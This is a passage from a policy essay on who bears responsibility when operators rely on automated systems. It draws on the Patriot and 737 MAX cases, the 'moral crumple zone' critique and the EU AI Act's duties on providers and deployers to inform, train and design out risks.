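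These requirements address much of what went wrong with the Patriot crews' training. But the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or state how much an operator must know. It also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials. The exemption covers weapons that protect bases or ships against sudden missile attacks. Patriot and AEGIS fit this description, but their design and training must still meet the directive's other requirements.

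### Whether these duties shift the blame

Critics argue that duties to inform and oversee can protect organisations at the operator's expense. Once the provider has listed a limit and the deployer has held a training session, an operator who misses the limit looks negligent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The Patriot commander whom the Army's board recommended reprimanding may be an example.

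Withholding information leaves operators worse off. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash had received no notice about MCAS, and some commentators still blamed the pilots. A dated notice also makes it easier to establish what the provider knew and whether the deployer passed it on. The three AI Act articles place their duties on providers and deployers, not on a clinician employed by a hospital. Article 9 also requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add protective measures for the remaining risks and supply information and training. A provider that could correct a fault like the one in MCAS by changing the design therefore could not rely on a warning alone.

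The critics have a stronger case where the law relies mainly on the user. A driver under Regulation 171 remains responsible even if the car fails to detect fog. A patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms has no hospital to check the system for her. The Act exempts people who use AI privately from the duties of deployers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). She needs that exemption, but it leaves her to rely on the provider's general notice.

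A notice should count in the provider's or deployer's defence only if an operator who had read it could have acted differently in the time available. The tests of operators help show whether that was possible. If trained clinicians still accept 24 of 30 wrong outputs, the hospital knows that its notice has not worked, and it bears more responsibility for the next accepted error than the clinician on duty.
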